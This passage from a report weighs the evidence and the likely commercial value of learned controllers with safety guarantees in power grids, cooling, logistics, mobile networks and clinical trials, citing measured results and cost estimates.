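The competition also doesn't yet require certificates in this report's sense. A tool must supply any counterexample it finds, but it doesn't have to supply a proof when it declares a property proven. Ladner and colleagues describe a requirement for proofs as a longer-term goal. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample at least once, including the winner, which did so once. An operator who relied on such a tool would have to trust the tool itself, a large program that runs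 on graphics processors.

### Learned control against predictive control

Researchers have compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control in power systems, buildings, greenhouses, traffic and chemical processes. Several of the best results come from combining the two, and *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the many attempts to do so.

Sacks and colleagues kept the structure of predictive control but replaced its inner optimisation with one that learns from experience. On a real quadrotor flying demanding trajectories, their method performed up to 27% better than the best conventional predictive controller while using fewer samples. It also beat a policy learned end to end by 19%. These gains are in how well the aircraft followed its path, and a proof of safety would have to come from elsewhere.

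Smaller experiments show that a network trained only to imitate a controller can break constraints. In *Constrained Deep Learning Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a network learned to copy a predictive controller for a pendulum on a laboratory rig. Over 30 runs, it broke the constraints 31 times on average. A copy trained to account for the constraints broke them 4 times on average and performed nearly as well as the original controller, but this training doesn't guarantee that the constraints will always hold.

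*Deep Learning Alternative to Explicit Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2020) reports a test of a learned controller on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The learned controller's total tracking error was less than half that of explicit model predictive control, which computes its control actions in advance and looks them up. Neither controller broke a limit. The explicit controller had to fit on a very small computer, so the margin might shrink on better hardware.

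### Learned solvers against exact ones

Power flow has the clearest measurements, because an exact solver provides a reference answer for every case. A learned solver is a neural network trained on many examples to predict all or part of the answer for a new case.

A learned solver can appear to beat the optimal cost by breaking the grid's limits. On a 30-bus grid, *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) found that three of five learned methods produced plans costing 0.03% to 0.11% less than the optimum because they slightly overloaded some lines. A simple neural network with no violations produced plans costing 0.04% more than the optimum, and answered in about half a millisecond.

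Results vary on larger grids and with more detailed physics. *GENCO* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.3% in its worst test case, and small violations remain. On a 2,312-bus grid, the method in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) produced a cost 2.4% higher than a standard solver's. In *DiffOPF* (2025), predictions from a newer kind of network led to plans 0.1% from the optimum on a 118-bus grid, compared with 10.9% for an older kind.

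Violations also depend on how engineers train and run the network. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that a network trained directly on penalties for breaking the limits violated them severely, and concludes that training on such grids needs a built-in power-flow solver. Running a separate procedure, called SLFS, when the trained network computes its answers cut violations by a factor of 10 to 1,000 compared with penalty training alone, with a modest rise in cost error.

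In nearly all these comparisons, the learned plan costs slightly more than the exact one. When the full physics is modeled, an even cheaper plan may exist, because standard solvers guarantee only a local optimum. The learned method's advantage is speed, and the value of that speed depends on how fast the alternatives are. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tested this by comparing a learned selector with a simple baseline. The selector predicts which constraints will matter in each case, and the solver enforces only those. The baseline always enforces a fixed list of every constraint that mattered in any training case. An unnecessary constraint does not change the answer, so the fixed list gives the exact optimum whenever it includes the constraints that matter.

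They also tested unit commitment, the problem of deciding which stations to run. There an unnecessary decision does cost money, because an idle station still burns fuel. These are their results on a 500-bus grid:

| Problem | Method | Time | Extra cost | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | Full solver | 173 s | none | none |
| Power flow | Fixed list | 2.22 ms | none | none |
| Power flow | Learned selection | 2.15 ms | near zero | 4.6% of cases, before repair |
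| Unit commitment | Mixed-integer solver, 5% tolerance | 17.3 s | reference | none |
| Unit commitment | Best fixed schedule | not reported | 10.1% | 2 of 30 days |
| Unit commitment | Best of 50 similar past schedules | 51 ms | 1.4% on days it could serve | 5 of 30 days |
| Unit commitment | Learned prediction with repair | 1.07 s | 0.2% | none |

For power flow, the learned method was about 80,000 times faster than the full solver, in line with claims in the field. A fixed list of constraints was about 78,000 times faster than the solver, with no violations. On a 118-bus grid, the learned method would have to be used about 100 million times to make up for its extra training. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi measured 43 networks of up to 9,591 buses and found that the median list had five constraints, with no trend in length as grids grew.

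Learning did help with unit commitment. It recovered almost all of the 10% that a fixed schedule loses, but only with a repair step, because the raw predictions failed on all 30 test days. The model is simplified, with a linear approximation of the physics and only eight daily demand patterns. An operator that already runs a mixed-integer solver can get the same 10% by waiting 17 seconds. On the 118-bus grid, the learned method was 161 times faster than the solver, but its schedules cost 2.9% more, which isn't worth it for a plan made the day before.

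### Where a margin can exist

A faster solver is worth money only when the existing one is still too slow after engineers have used the easy shortcuts. This could happen if an operator must re-plan every few seconds, or compare thousands of possible futures before choosing a plan. The solver may then have to stop early with a wide optimality gap, and a quick learned plan could be cheaper than the best one the solver has found by then. The solver's bound is still useful, because the operator can trust a learned plan if the solver can show that it is within, say, 1% of the best and a separate check confirms that it meets every constraint.

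A shielded policy may also help where the plant model is poor. A predictive controller uses its model both to stay safe and to predict what will earn the most, whereas a shielded policy can use a crude model for safety and learn the rest from experience. In the reservoir, the bound |w| ≤ 1 is enough for the proof, and the policy can learn that inflow rises on certain afternoons. The gain over predictive control should be largest where a plant's behavior is easy to bound but hard to predict. Even there, an engineer could instead give the predictive controller a learned forecast and keep its robust guarantee, so the relevant comparison is often with that improved controller. If the bound is wrong, both the shielded policy and the predictive controller lose their guarantees.

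The third opportunity is in operations with many interacting parts. Dalrymple looked for problems whose main difficulty was having "a lot of moving parts", and wanted the same problem at several sizes so that the advantage could show as the problem grew. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's results suggest that size alone is not enough. In unit commitment, a fixed schedule's loss stayed at 7–9% as the number of stations rose twelvefold. The learned method's advantage came from the cost of unnecessary decisions, not from the size of the grid.

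A fixed list of constraints can still fail when the grid's configuration changes. When Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi took single lines and generators out of service on the 118-bus grid, the list of constraints grew from 9 to 57. Even a list of every constraint seen in one group of configurations missed at least one in 17% of new configurations. The effect almost vanished on a 2,000-bus grid, so an operator would have to measure it on its own network. Their statistical test for this accepted the fixed list on the large grid and rejected it on the small one at a 5% risk.

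Certifying many parts together is harder than certifying one. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits a long task into shorter ones, learns a policy and a supermartingale for each, and combines them into one guarantee. The risks add up, so if each of ten stages is guaranteed to succeed with 99% probability, whatever happened in earlier stages, the guarantee for the whole task is about 90%. The method reduces this loss by tightening the guarantees on individual stages and skipping constraints that the overall result does not need.

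The competition's control certificates cover at most six state variables, and a factory may have hundreds. At that size, a shield is the practical option, but it needs a backup that works for the whole plant. A predictive controller with a robust guarantee could be that backup, as the thermostat is in the cold store.

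## What could it earn in power grids, factories and logistics?

Funders and suppliers often describe an opportunity by the size of the industry around it. A controller can improve only the costs that depend on its decisions, so a buyer needs a smaller number:

Addressable value per year = cost base × share the controller decides × feasible improvement × adoption

The cost base is the operation's annual spending, and the share is the part of that spending that depends on the controller's decisions. The feasible improvement is the gain over the baseline controller after engineers have done what they can with ordinary optimisation software. Adoption is the fraction of sites that would install the new controller.

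Suppose a chain of frozen-food warehouses spends £40m a year on electricity. Compressors account for 60% of that, better timing would cut the cost of running them by 8%, and half of the warehouses have enough insulation to allow it. The chain could then save £0.96m a year. None of these factors looks unusually low, but together they limit the saving to 2.4% of the electricity bill.

### Britain's balancing bill

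The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, has to match supply with demand every second and keep the flow on every line within its limit. It does this partly by paying power stations, batteries and large users to change their plans, and these payments make up most of the balancing costs. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing the grid at £7bn "over 2022/3" and argues that even small improvements in energy could bring huge savings.

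ARIA gives no source, but the figure matches one from a trade body, the Nuclear Industry Association. Its *Cost of matching electricity supply and demand hits new two-year high* reaches £7bn by adding together the calendar years 2022 and 2023. That total includes £2.85bn for 2023, and the association's earlier *Cost of matching electricity supply and demand in 2022 surpasses £4 billion* (2023) put 2022 at £4.19bn. Most readers would take "2022/3" to mean one financial year, for which the operator's own total was £3.8bn.

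| Financial year | Balancing cost |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £3.1bn |
| 2022–23 | £3.8bn |
| 2023–24 | £2.4bn |
| 2024–25 | £2.7bn |
| 2025–26 | £3.1bn |

The first three figures come from Energy Jobline's *ESO: Balancing costs drop by £1.4bn*, which relays the operator's accounts, and the fourth comes from pv magazine. The last is £3,093m in NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), less than half of ARIA's number. Costs have risen since then, with a record £553m for September 2026 according to Media Drum World's *Britain’s grid paid record sums to switch wind off and gas on* (2026).

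Most of the movement comes from weather and fuel prices. NESO publishes a benchmark that it fits to the previous three years:

Monthly cost in £m = 28.76 + 0.87 × wholesale price in £/MWh + 23.51 × wind output in TWh

An extra terawatt-hour of wind in a month therefore adds about £24m to the bill, and a £10 rise in the wholesale price adds about £9m. For 2025–26 the formula predicts £2,936m, within about 5% of what NESO spent. It describes costs under the existing control room, so it can't show how much a better one would save. Because wind and wholesale prices affect the bill this much, a fall from one year to the next is weak evidence that new software saved money.

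### Wires, rules and dispatch

When a power line is full, NESO pays generators on one side of it to produce less and generators on the other side to produce more. Most of Britain's wind power is in Scotland and most of the demand is in England, so on windy days NESO pays Scottish wind farms to stop and, usually, gas plants further south to start. The National Audit Office's *Delays to electricity grid upgrades risk higher consumer bills* puts these constraint costs at £1.9bn in 2025–26, or about 61% of the balancing bill.

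The last week of November 2026 was an extreme case. According to IBTimes UK's *Great Britain Gets Three Days of Electricity Margin Notices for First Time*, maintenance had cut transmission capacity between northern and southern Scotland to about half of its 3.4 GW maximum. The country had about 7 GW to spare, yet NESO warned three days running that it might run short. On 26 November, balancing cost more than £60m. Watts (2026), in *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days*, points out that every warning excluded more power because of network limits than the shortfall it described, and concludes that Britain "was short of wires". An optimiser could have chosen cheaper replacement plants on 26 November, but it could not have moved more wind power between northern and southern Scotland.

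New lines would remove much of the constraint cost, and the sums involved are far larger than anything software could save. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimates that the grid needs £70bn of investment between 2025 and 2031, and the National Audit Office warns that constraint costs could reach £7.8bn a year by 2030 without concerted action. NESO calculates that delaying its recommended network by a year could raise net costs by up to £7.5bn. These forecasts are uncertain, and the supplier EDF argues that constraint costs are rising more slowly than NESO expected.

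Market rules account for another part of constraint costs. Britain has one wholesale price, so traders can sell Scottish wind power that the grid can't deliver, and NESO then has to undo the sale. Reforms to pricing and operation could reduce these costs, but a controller cannot make them either. *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026), a modelling study by the consultancy LCP Delta, finds that a package of such reforms could cut constraint costs in 2030 by up to 60%.

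Dispatch can still choose which plants, batteries and users to call on, and when, which leaves some room to save money. Turning plants up costs much more than turning wind down. On one autumn day in 2026, Media Drum World reports, wind farms received almost £7m to turn down, while gas plants and other generators received more than £40m to turn up. The average cost of an action to relieve a full line fell from £167 per MWh in 2023 to £129 in 2024, according to NESO, so the choice of action and the prices on offer both matter.

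The skip rate is another sign of slack. It measures the share of cheaper power that the control room passes over while accepting more expensive power, excluding actions it takes for network reasons. NESO's combined rate was 30% in March 2026, and NESO reports 39% for July. Batteries did worse on a different measure. Modo Energy, a firm that analyses battery markets, calculates in *ME BESS GB* that in August NESO took only 5% of the battery offers that were cheap enough to use.

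Some skips are sensible, since a battery may be nearly empty or in the wrong place. But NESO has already reduced the problem with conventional software, without proving anything about a learned controller. Until December 2023, its old dispatch system made it hard for the control room to instruct many small units at once. NESO then introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which sends instructions in bulk, and by March 2026 the volume of battery dispatch was more than fifteen times its level in April 2023. Modo Energy estimates that batteries have saved consumers £188m since December 2024, or roughly £100m a year. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that NESO and Ofgem are now looking at further dispatch reform.

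Line capacity also depends on planning. Grid owners have to take lines out of service for maintenance, and NESO decides with them when to do this and how to route power in the meantime. NESO says this work saved £329m in March 2026, when the whole balancing bill was £373m. One change to how it ran the network between Elstree and Rye House, north of London, accounted for £29.8m. These figures depend on NESO's own estimates of what would have happened otherwise, which are hard to check. Even if the true savings were half as large, planners would already be saving a lot with existing tools, and a new controller could add only the savings they miss.

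### An estimate for balancing

The formula now gives a rough range. Besides the constraint costs, the bill contains about £1.2bn for reserves, frequency control and other services. A cautious estimate might let the controller decide half of that and a tenth of the constraint costs, which is about 25% of the total. A generous one might allow it all of the £1.2bn and a fifth of the constraint costs, which is about 50%. (The shares and improvements are illustrative.)

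| | Headline | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost base | £7bn | £3.1bn | £3.1bn |
| Share the controller decides | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Feasible improvement | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Adoption | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Value per year | £350m | £39m | £155m |

Adoption is 100% because there is only one system operator. Over ten years at a 5% discount rate, the cautious case is worth about £0.3bn and the generous case about £1.2bn. Savings on balancing come near Dalrymple's target of billions of pounds only on generous assumptions. To reach his £1bn a year, NESO would have to save almost a third of its balancing bill.

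NESO would not keep the money, either. It recovers balancing costs through a charge that ends up in consumers' bills, and in 2025–26 Ofgem stopped scoring those costs against a fixed benchmark. According to NESO's *Balancing costs*, cutting them may need more spending elsewhere, so bills don't always fall by the same amount. Incentives can change what companies look for. SSEN Transmission, which owns the grid in northern Scotland, reports nearly £300m in savings for consumers and credits an Ofgem-regulated incentive with supporting its work with NESO on changes of this kind.

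A proof might be worth more than these figures if it helped NESO use more of each power line's capacity. NESO leaves part of that capacity unused to meet the N-1 criterion, but it can use more if something will reliably correct any overload within seconds of a fault. NESO already buys such a service, called an intertrip, which automatically disconnects a generator when a line fails. It calculates that intertrips at two bottlenecks, together with several voltage and stability contracts, saved about £118.6m between April 2025 and February 2026.

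An intertrip follows a simple rule at a few sites, whereas a learned controller might coordinate thousands of batteries and factories to do the same job. NESO would need strong evidence that the controller works before relying on it to load a line more heavily, because a failure could overload the neighbouring lines too. If the controller cut constraint costs by 5%, it would save about £95m a year. The guarantee itself would earn this money, because it would let existing lines carry some of the power that would otherwise need new ones. The proof would be much harder than one about a reservoir or a cold store, because the model would have to cover the communication links and the behaviour of every device.

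### AI on the grid so far

Around 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discussed this market with National Grid, which then ran the system. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped to save 10% of the country's energy use "just from optimisation", according to Current±'s *National Grid in talks to use AI to help manage supply*. DeepMind was particularly interested in predicting peaks in demand and supply. National Grid was more reserved, and its spokesperson in Silicon UK's *Google DeepMind In Talks With UK National Grid* described a "very early" look at the potential. By 2019 the talks had ended without a deal.

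Neither company published a technical explanation, so it's unclear whether reliability was the obstacle. The 10% was never a plausible target for dispatch, because a system operator chooses which plants run but has little influence over how much energy homes and factories use. Better forecasts could have helped the operator without needing a certificate, since a forecast doesn't control anything, and a control room can compare it with the outcome every day and stop using it if it performs badly. Forecasts still need improvement. NESO's average error in forecasting demand was 682 MW in 2025–26, worse than the five-year average of 628 MW, with solar output the largest cause.

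In a more recent trial, National Grid and its partners sent more than 200 simulated grid events to a London data centre over five days in December 2025, and AI software adjusted the site's power use in response. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) reports that the site met every request, cut demand by up to 40% and held reductions for as long as ten hours while its computing jobs ran normally. It also shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* suggests that AI data centres could return more than 2 GW to the grid when needed.

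The test used simulated events at a single site, and the partners reported their own results. Even after more than 200 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. That would be acceptable for shaving an evening peak, since NESO can call on something else, but far too high for the intertrip role. An operator could therefore sell peak shaving after ordinary testing of the software, but would need much stronger assurance to sell intertrip with the same software.

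### Cooling systems and process plants

Cooling is the best-known success for learned control. ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid* repeats Google's claim that AI cut the energy for cooling its data centres by 40%, but doesn't give the baseline. Later results have clearer baselines. In 2018, Google reported that letting the AI operate the cooling directly in several data centres saved about 30% on average compared with performance before AI control. In 2022, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported that reinforcement learning saved about 9% and 13% compared with the existing rule-based control in live experiments at two commercial sites, conducted with the building-systems company Trane.

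The smaller numbers are a better guide for other buildings, because most owners would be replacing a competent rule-based system. An office complex that spends £1m a year on cooling would save £100,000 a year from a 10% cut, worth £0.77m over ten years at a 5% discount rate. With the invented costs from the earlier company example (£15m for the model and proof, and £1m a year in upkeep), 30 such buildings would have to share one model to break even. Adapting the model to each building would also have to cost well under £0.77m for the owner to benefit.

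Google used AI to control data centre cooling without a formal proof of safety. The AI sent a recommendation every five minutes, and the data centre's own control system checked it against limits that the operators had set. Operators could take over at any time, which returned the site to its ordinary rules. This resembles the Simplex architecture but lacks the proof that the backup can always recover. Testing and a manual override were enough for Google because operators have some minutes to act when a server room overheats, and the worst result is usually damaged or idle equipment.

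Savings in process plants also depend on the controls already installed. Advanced process control is software, mostly model predictive control, that directs a plant's basic controllers to keep the plant close to its most profitable operating point. In a 2005 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory guide for American refineries, Worrell and Galitsky put typical savings from better process control at around 5% for plants without up-to-date systems, so a plant that already has them would gain less.

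A learned controller can bring large improvements where older control methods never worked. In 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR used reinforcement learning to run part of a distillation process in Japan for 35 days. Existing controllers had not coped with this part of the plant, so operators had been adjusting valves by hand. After the trial, JSR adopted the system for regular use, and Yokogawa reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control. This is weak evidence of what a learned controller would save in the many units where predictive control already works.

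JSR's engineers tested the controller on a simulator and reviewed its recommendations before it ran the plant. A chemical plant also has separate protective systems that shut it down when pressure or temperature goes too high, whichever controller is running. A proof about the learned controller would add little to these protections unless it let the plant run closer to its limits. That can be profitable because the best operating point is often at a limit, so a buyer might pay for a tighter guarantee that allowed it.

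### Delivery routes at UPS

For logistics, the benchmark is ORION, the system the parcel company UPS built to plan its drivers' rounds. A typical driver makes well over a hundred stops a day, and there are far too many possible orders for a computer to check them all. ORION searches for a good order without proving that it is the best, and UPS sends no certificate with the route.

UPS began work on ORION, its route-planning system, in 2003 and finished installing it across its 55,000 American routes in 2016. A 2017 account by Holland and colleagues, engineers at UPS, put the cost at more than $295m and the expected saving at $300m to $400m a year. That saving is consistent with UPS's estimate that cutting one mile from every driver's day would save about $50m a year, since ORION cut six to eight miles. At full scale, the project would repay its cost in about a year, but UPS took more than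 a decade to reach that scale.

Even this well-known saving was only about 0.6% of UPS's 2016 revenue of roughly $61bn. Driving distance accounts for only part of the cost of delivering a parcel, and experienced drivers were already good at choosing routes.

The delay had more to do with maps and drivers than with safety. UPS had to correct its map data, because a short route may be useless if the map puts the loading dock on the wrong street. Early routes also looked strange to drivers, who knew which customers wanted a morning delivery and disliked a different order every day. The engineers had to make the routes more consistent, which gave up some of the mileage savings, and then train managers and drivers to trust the routes. A formal specification would have needed the same information about docks, customers and habits.

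A bad route wastes some of a driver's time and fuel. The driver can ignore it, and the company can compare a depot that uses the system with one that doesn't, so a trial is a cheaper way for an operator to learn than a proof. A proof could be more useful for warehouse robots that work beside people, because a guarantee about speed and distance could let them work faster and closer to people.

### Mobile networks

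Most of a mobile network's electricity goes to its base stations, which use a lot of power even when few phones are active. Software can save energy by switching off some radio channels at night and switching them back on when traffic rises. The hard part is doing this without dropping calls or leaving gaps in coverage.

In 2023, BT introduced such a system, which it calls cell sleep, on the 4G sites of its British network EE. Machine learning finds the quiet periods at each site. BT estimated a saving of up to 2 kWh per site per day and about 4.5 million kWh a year across the network, or £0.9m a year at 20p per kWh. More aggressive methods should save more, particularly on 5G equipment, but the saving can be this small when the controller manages only a few channels in the quietest hours.

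BT needed no formal proof to switch on cell sleep, because the system leaves other channels running and wakes the sleeping ones when demand grows. A stronger guarantee could matter if an operator wanted to shut down whole sites. The specification might then require that every phone in the area can reach an emergency service within a few seconds, with at most a stated probability of failure. The world model would need to describe radio coverage street by street, including coverage from the rival networks that carry emergency calls when one network is down.

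### The funded pilots

Dalrymple's programme paid for pilots in these fields. SAGEflex and SAINTES dealt with energy, Net AI worked on radio networks, and SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) studied the supply of medicines. The 2024 call for proposals offered £5.4m to fund about ten teams until the end of March 2026. The teams were to find out what customers needed, obtain data or simulators, record how operators currently worked, and design test problems of increasing difficulty. They were to draft models and specifications by hand, since the AI tools for writing them did not yet exist.

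Measured savings were due only in a second phase, which ARIA cancelled. ARIA's page for the programme that Dalrymple founded highlights the findings of one pilot, SAILS, but gives no savings or performance figures for SAGEflex, SAINTES or Net AI's project. None of these three therefore provides a value for the improvement factor in the formula, and their funding is not evidence of a commercial gain.

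The start-up HASH led SAILS. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes and, by ARIA's account, identified and validated the most promising uses. The team is now working with companies to test products that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. Neither ARIA nor HASH has published what share of the people interviewed named reliability as their obstacle, or what any of them would pay.

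HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, wrote in May 2026 that proofs of safety could open up critical fields where nobody can otherwise rely on large language models with confidence. Dalrymple's programme has the same premise, but HASH sells into the market it describes. Vilkinsons added that HASH's models also serve ordinary simulation, decision support and process optimisation, and he invited manufacturers and supply-chain companies outside chemicals and biopharma to become test partners.

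A drug distributor could want all of that without wanting a proof. Its planners may lack a reliable picture of where stock is, or two companies may refuse to share their data. A good model would help with the first problem even if nobody verified a controller built on it. A sales trial could separate demand for the planning tool from demand for the proof. HASH would offer similar customers the same tool with and without a certificate, price the certificate to reflect the extra work, and count how many paid for it.

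## What could it earn in clinical trials and drug manufacturing?

A drug company can't sell a medicine until regulators accept numerical evidence that it works, and it must then show that every batch matches what they approved. Drug makers therefore already pay for assurance, and a successful drug often sells for many times what it costs to make. In its 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple's programme suggested verified controllers for drug supply chains, for adjusting clinical trials while they run, and for tuning the bioreactors that produce vaccines and antibodies. The SAILS pilot later studied the supply chain use.

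### What a trial design can guarantee

In a clinical trial, a controller would decide which treatment the next patient receives, when to drop a dose and when to stop the trial. The world model gives the probability of each outcome for a patient on each treatment. The main specification limits the false-positive rate, the chance of concluding that an ineffective drug works. Regulators usually expect this rate to be at most 2.5%.

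If a trial treats a fixed number of patients and tests the result once, the limit follows from a textbook formula. The formula no longer applies if the company tests the data as they accumulate. Five such tests, each at the 5% level (counting errors in both directions), give an overall error rate of about 14%. Since the 1970s, statisticians have corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test.

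A later correction works much like the reservoir's shield. Before the trial, statisticians split it into two stages and fix the weight that each stage's result will carry. After the first stage, anyone, including a learned controller, may choose the size of the second. If the drug has no effect, the second stage's test result follows the same bell curve whatever size is chosen, and so does the weighted total. The false-positive rate therefore stays at 2.5% however badly the controller chooses. The fixed weights do lose some information. If the stages carry equal weight and the controller enrols 100 patients in the first and 300 in the second, those 400 patients give about as much evidence as 373 would under the best weighting.

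A similar bound can protect patients. Early trials raise the dose in steps, and many use a rule called 3+3. Three patients take a dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next group takes a higher one. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a severe side effect. Otherwise, the trial closes that dose permanently. If a dose would severely harm half the people who take it, the chance that the trial moves past it is 0.5³ + 3 × 0.5³ × 0.5³, or about 17%. If risk rises with dose, the chance that no more than six patients ever take a dose that dangerous is therefore at least about 83%, whatever algorithm chooses among the open doses.

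The 3+3 rule has a 17% chance of passing a dose that causes severe side effects in half of patients. A stricter rule that required six patients without a severe side effect would cut that chance to 1.6%. But it would also reject a dose that severely harms only one patient in ten 47% of the time, compared with 9% under 3+3. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to pass the more harmful dose or reject the safer one. These probabilities don't cover harm that appears after the observation period, which often lasts only a few weeks.

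### Bounds for designs without a formula

Many modern designs don't fit these rules. A trial might compare four doses, assign more patients to the ones that look better and stop some groups early. Its false-positive rate depends on quantities nobody knows, such as how often untreated patients recover. Statisticians can pick values for the unknowns, simulate the trial many times and count the false positives. But this estimates the rate only at the values they picked, and the worst case may lie between them.

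For this reason, regulators were long wary of simulation. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Michael Sklar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2009 panel in Washington that repeated the view that simulation cannot prove control of the error rate. As of 2018, European regulators wanted a special justification for any design that relied on simulation alone, especially if an alternative had an analytical proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2019 that estimating the error rate under every possible assumption would often be impossible.

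Sklar and colleagues fill the gaps between the simulated points with a mathematical bound. If two sets of assumptions are close together, they produce similar data, so the false-positive rate can't change much from one to the other. For normally distributed responses with a standard deviation of 1, their bound reduces to:

rate at distance v ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/f) − √s)²), with s = nv²/2

Here f is an upper limit on the rate at the simulated point, and n is the largest number of patients whose data inform the unknown average.

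Suppose a million simulated trials at one point give a rate of 2.35%. The true rate there is then below 2.40% with 99.9% confidence. With 400 patients, the rate is then at most 2.47% anywhere within 0.0005 of that point, so the 2.5% limit also holds between simulated points. Points ten times as far apart would give a bound of 3.1%, which is too high to show that the limit holds.

At the finer spacing, a range one unit wide needs 1,000 points, and a design with four such unknowns would need a trillion. But the bound reaches further where false positives are rare. If the limit at a point is 0.1%, the bound covers everything within 0.05, 100 times as far, so a program can concentrate its points near the worst cases. The paper's main example is a Bayesian design with four unknowns that combines Phase II, which usually selects a dose, with Phase III, the large final test. A regulator could rerun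 the simulations, but would have to trust the simulation code, which is longer than a proof checker.

*Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. Its method estimates the unknowns from the trial's own data and simulates from those estimates. Its proof of error control applies as the experiment grows without limit, so the proof gives less assurance to a company testing a rare-disease drug on 60 people.

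### What a day of delay costs

In 2024, Smith, DiMasi and Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that a day's delay costs about $500,000 in lost or postponed sales, plus about $40,000 in direct costs for a Phase II or III trial. Older industry estimates were as high as several million dollars a day. The sales figure is revenue, not profit, and applies only if the drug reaches the market. Success rates that the American trade body BIO published for 2011 to 2020 imply that about 52% of drugs entering Phase III win approval. The expected cost of a day's delay in Phase III is therefore about 0.52 × $500,000 + $40,000, or $300,000.

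A controller can save only the days that depend on the trial's design. The timetable below is invented, and real timetables vary a lot by disease.

| Part of the trial | Months | What mainly determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 6 | Contracts, ethics review and regulatory permission |
| Recruitment | 18 | Number of patients needed, and how fast clinics find them |
| Following the last patient | 6 | How quickly the disease and the drug act |
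| Cleaning and analysing data | 3 | Staff, software and data quality |

The design affects recruitment because it determines how many patients the trial needs. It can do little about the time biology takes, since a cancer trial that measures survival has to wait until enough patients have died.

An established trial design already saves some of this time by including one early analysis, after half the patients have finished. If the drug works as well as the company hopes, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect stops at that analysis about 31% of the time. Half the patients have finished 15 months after recruitment starts, and the analysis takes another month, so stopping then saves eight months. The average saving for such a drug is about 2.5 months out of 33, or 7.5%. The trial has already recruited 89% of its patients when it stops, so stopping early reduces enrollment only slightly.

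That design needs no AI, so it is the baseline controller. If a learned design needed 5% fewer patients than the baseline with the same reliability, recruitment would end 27 days sooner, which is worth about $8m. A simulation proof mostly takes computing time and the work of a few statisticians, so even this small gain on one trial could pay for it. If clinics recruited twice as fast, the trial would save nine months, worth about $80m, without any proof.

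Combining Phases II and III could save more. If a joint trial removed a six-month gap between them, the sales gain would be about $14m, allowing for the fact that only about 15% of drugs entering Phase II reach the market. Proofs like those Sklar and colleagues developed would be useful here, because choosing a dose and testing it on some of the same patients raises the false-positive rate by an amount that is hard to calculate.

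Dalrymple's programme also funded work on trial design. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs trials for drug makers, announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida's group at the University of Oxford and called unreliability a critical barrier to AI in healthcare. The US FDA has asked for comments on a pilot programme for using AI to optimise early-phase trials. Lindus Health's *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline* supports the pilot and calls for both the drug maker and the company running the trial to be accountable for the AI.

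### What regulators accept

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, in June 2025. Eglovitch (2025), in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*, reports that the draft defines an adaptive design as one with changes planned in advance and based on data from the trial's participants. A learned controller could probably qualify if the company fixed its decision rule before the trial began, but qualifying would be harder if the controller changed its rule during the trial.

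The explanatory note to ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says adaptive designs could speed up drug development without lowering standards. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft covers control of the false-positive rate, estimates of effect size and the integrity of the trial. A proof about error rates helps only with control of the false-positive rate. It can't show, for example, that staff who learned the interim results kept them from influencing later patients.

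*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies praised the draft E20 guideline overall but complained that they would have to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. In comments published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), ACRO, a trade association for companies that run trials, said the lack of an international guideline had been a hurdle. ICH members adopted an annex on good clinical practice at their June 2026 assembly. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists other guidelines that are making good progress, but E20 isn't among them.

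The FDA's rules on Bayesian trials are still a draft. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a set of probabilities for how well the drug works, and update it as results arrive, so a company can use evidence from earlier trials. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) supports using these methods for a trial's main conclusion. The FDA expects them to be especially valuable in trials for rare diseases and in children, where few patients are available.

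*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that companies have to state what counts as success, justify the prior, and study in advance how the design performs, often by simulation. They can adjust a Bayesian design to meet the traditional limit on false positives, or agree on a different measure with the FDA. The draft does not require a formal proof. A proven bound over the whole range of cases could settle arguments about which ones to simulate, and at $300,000 a day, shortening those discussions by even a week would be valuable. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the borrowed evidence applies to the new patients.

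### How a bioreactor earns money

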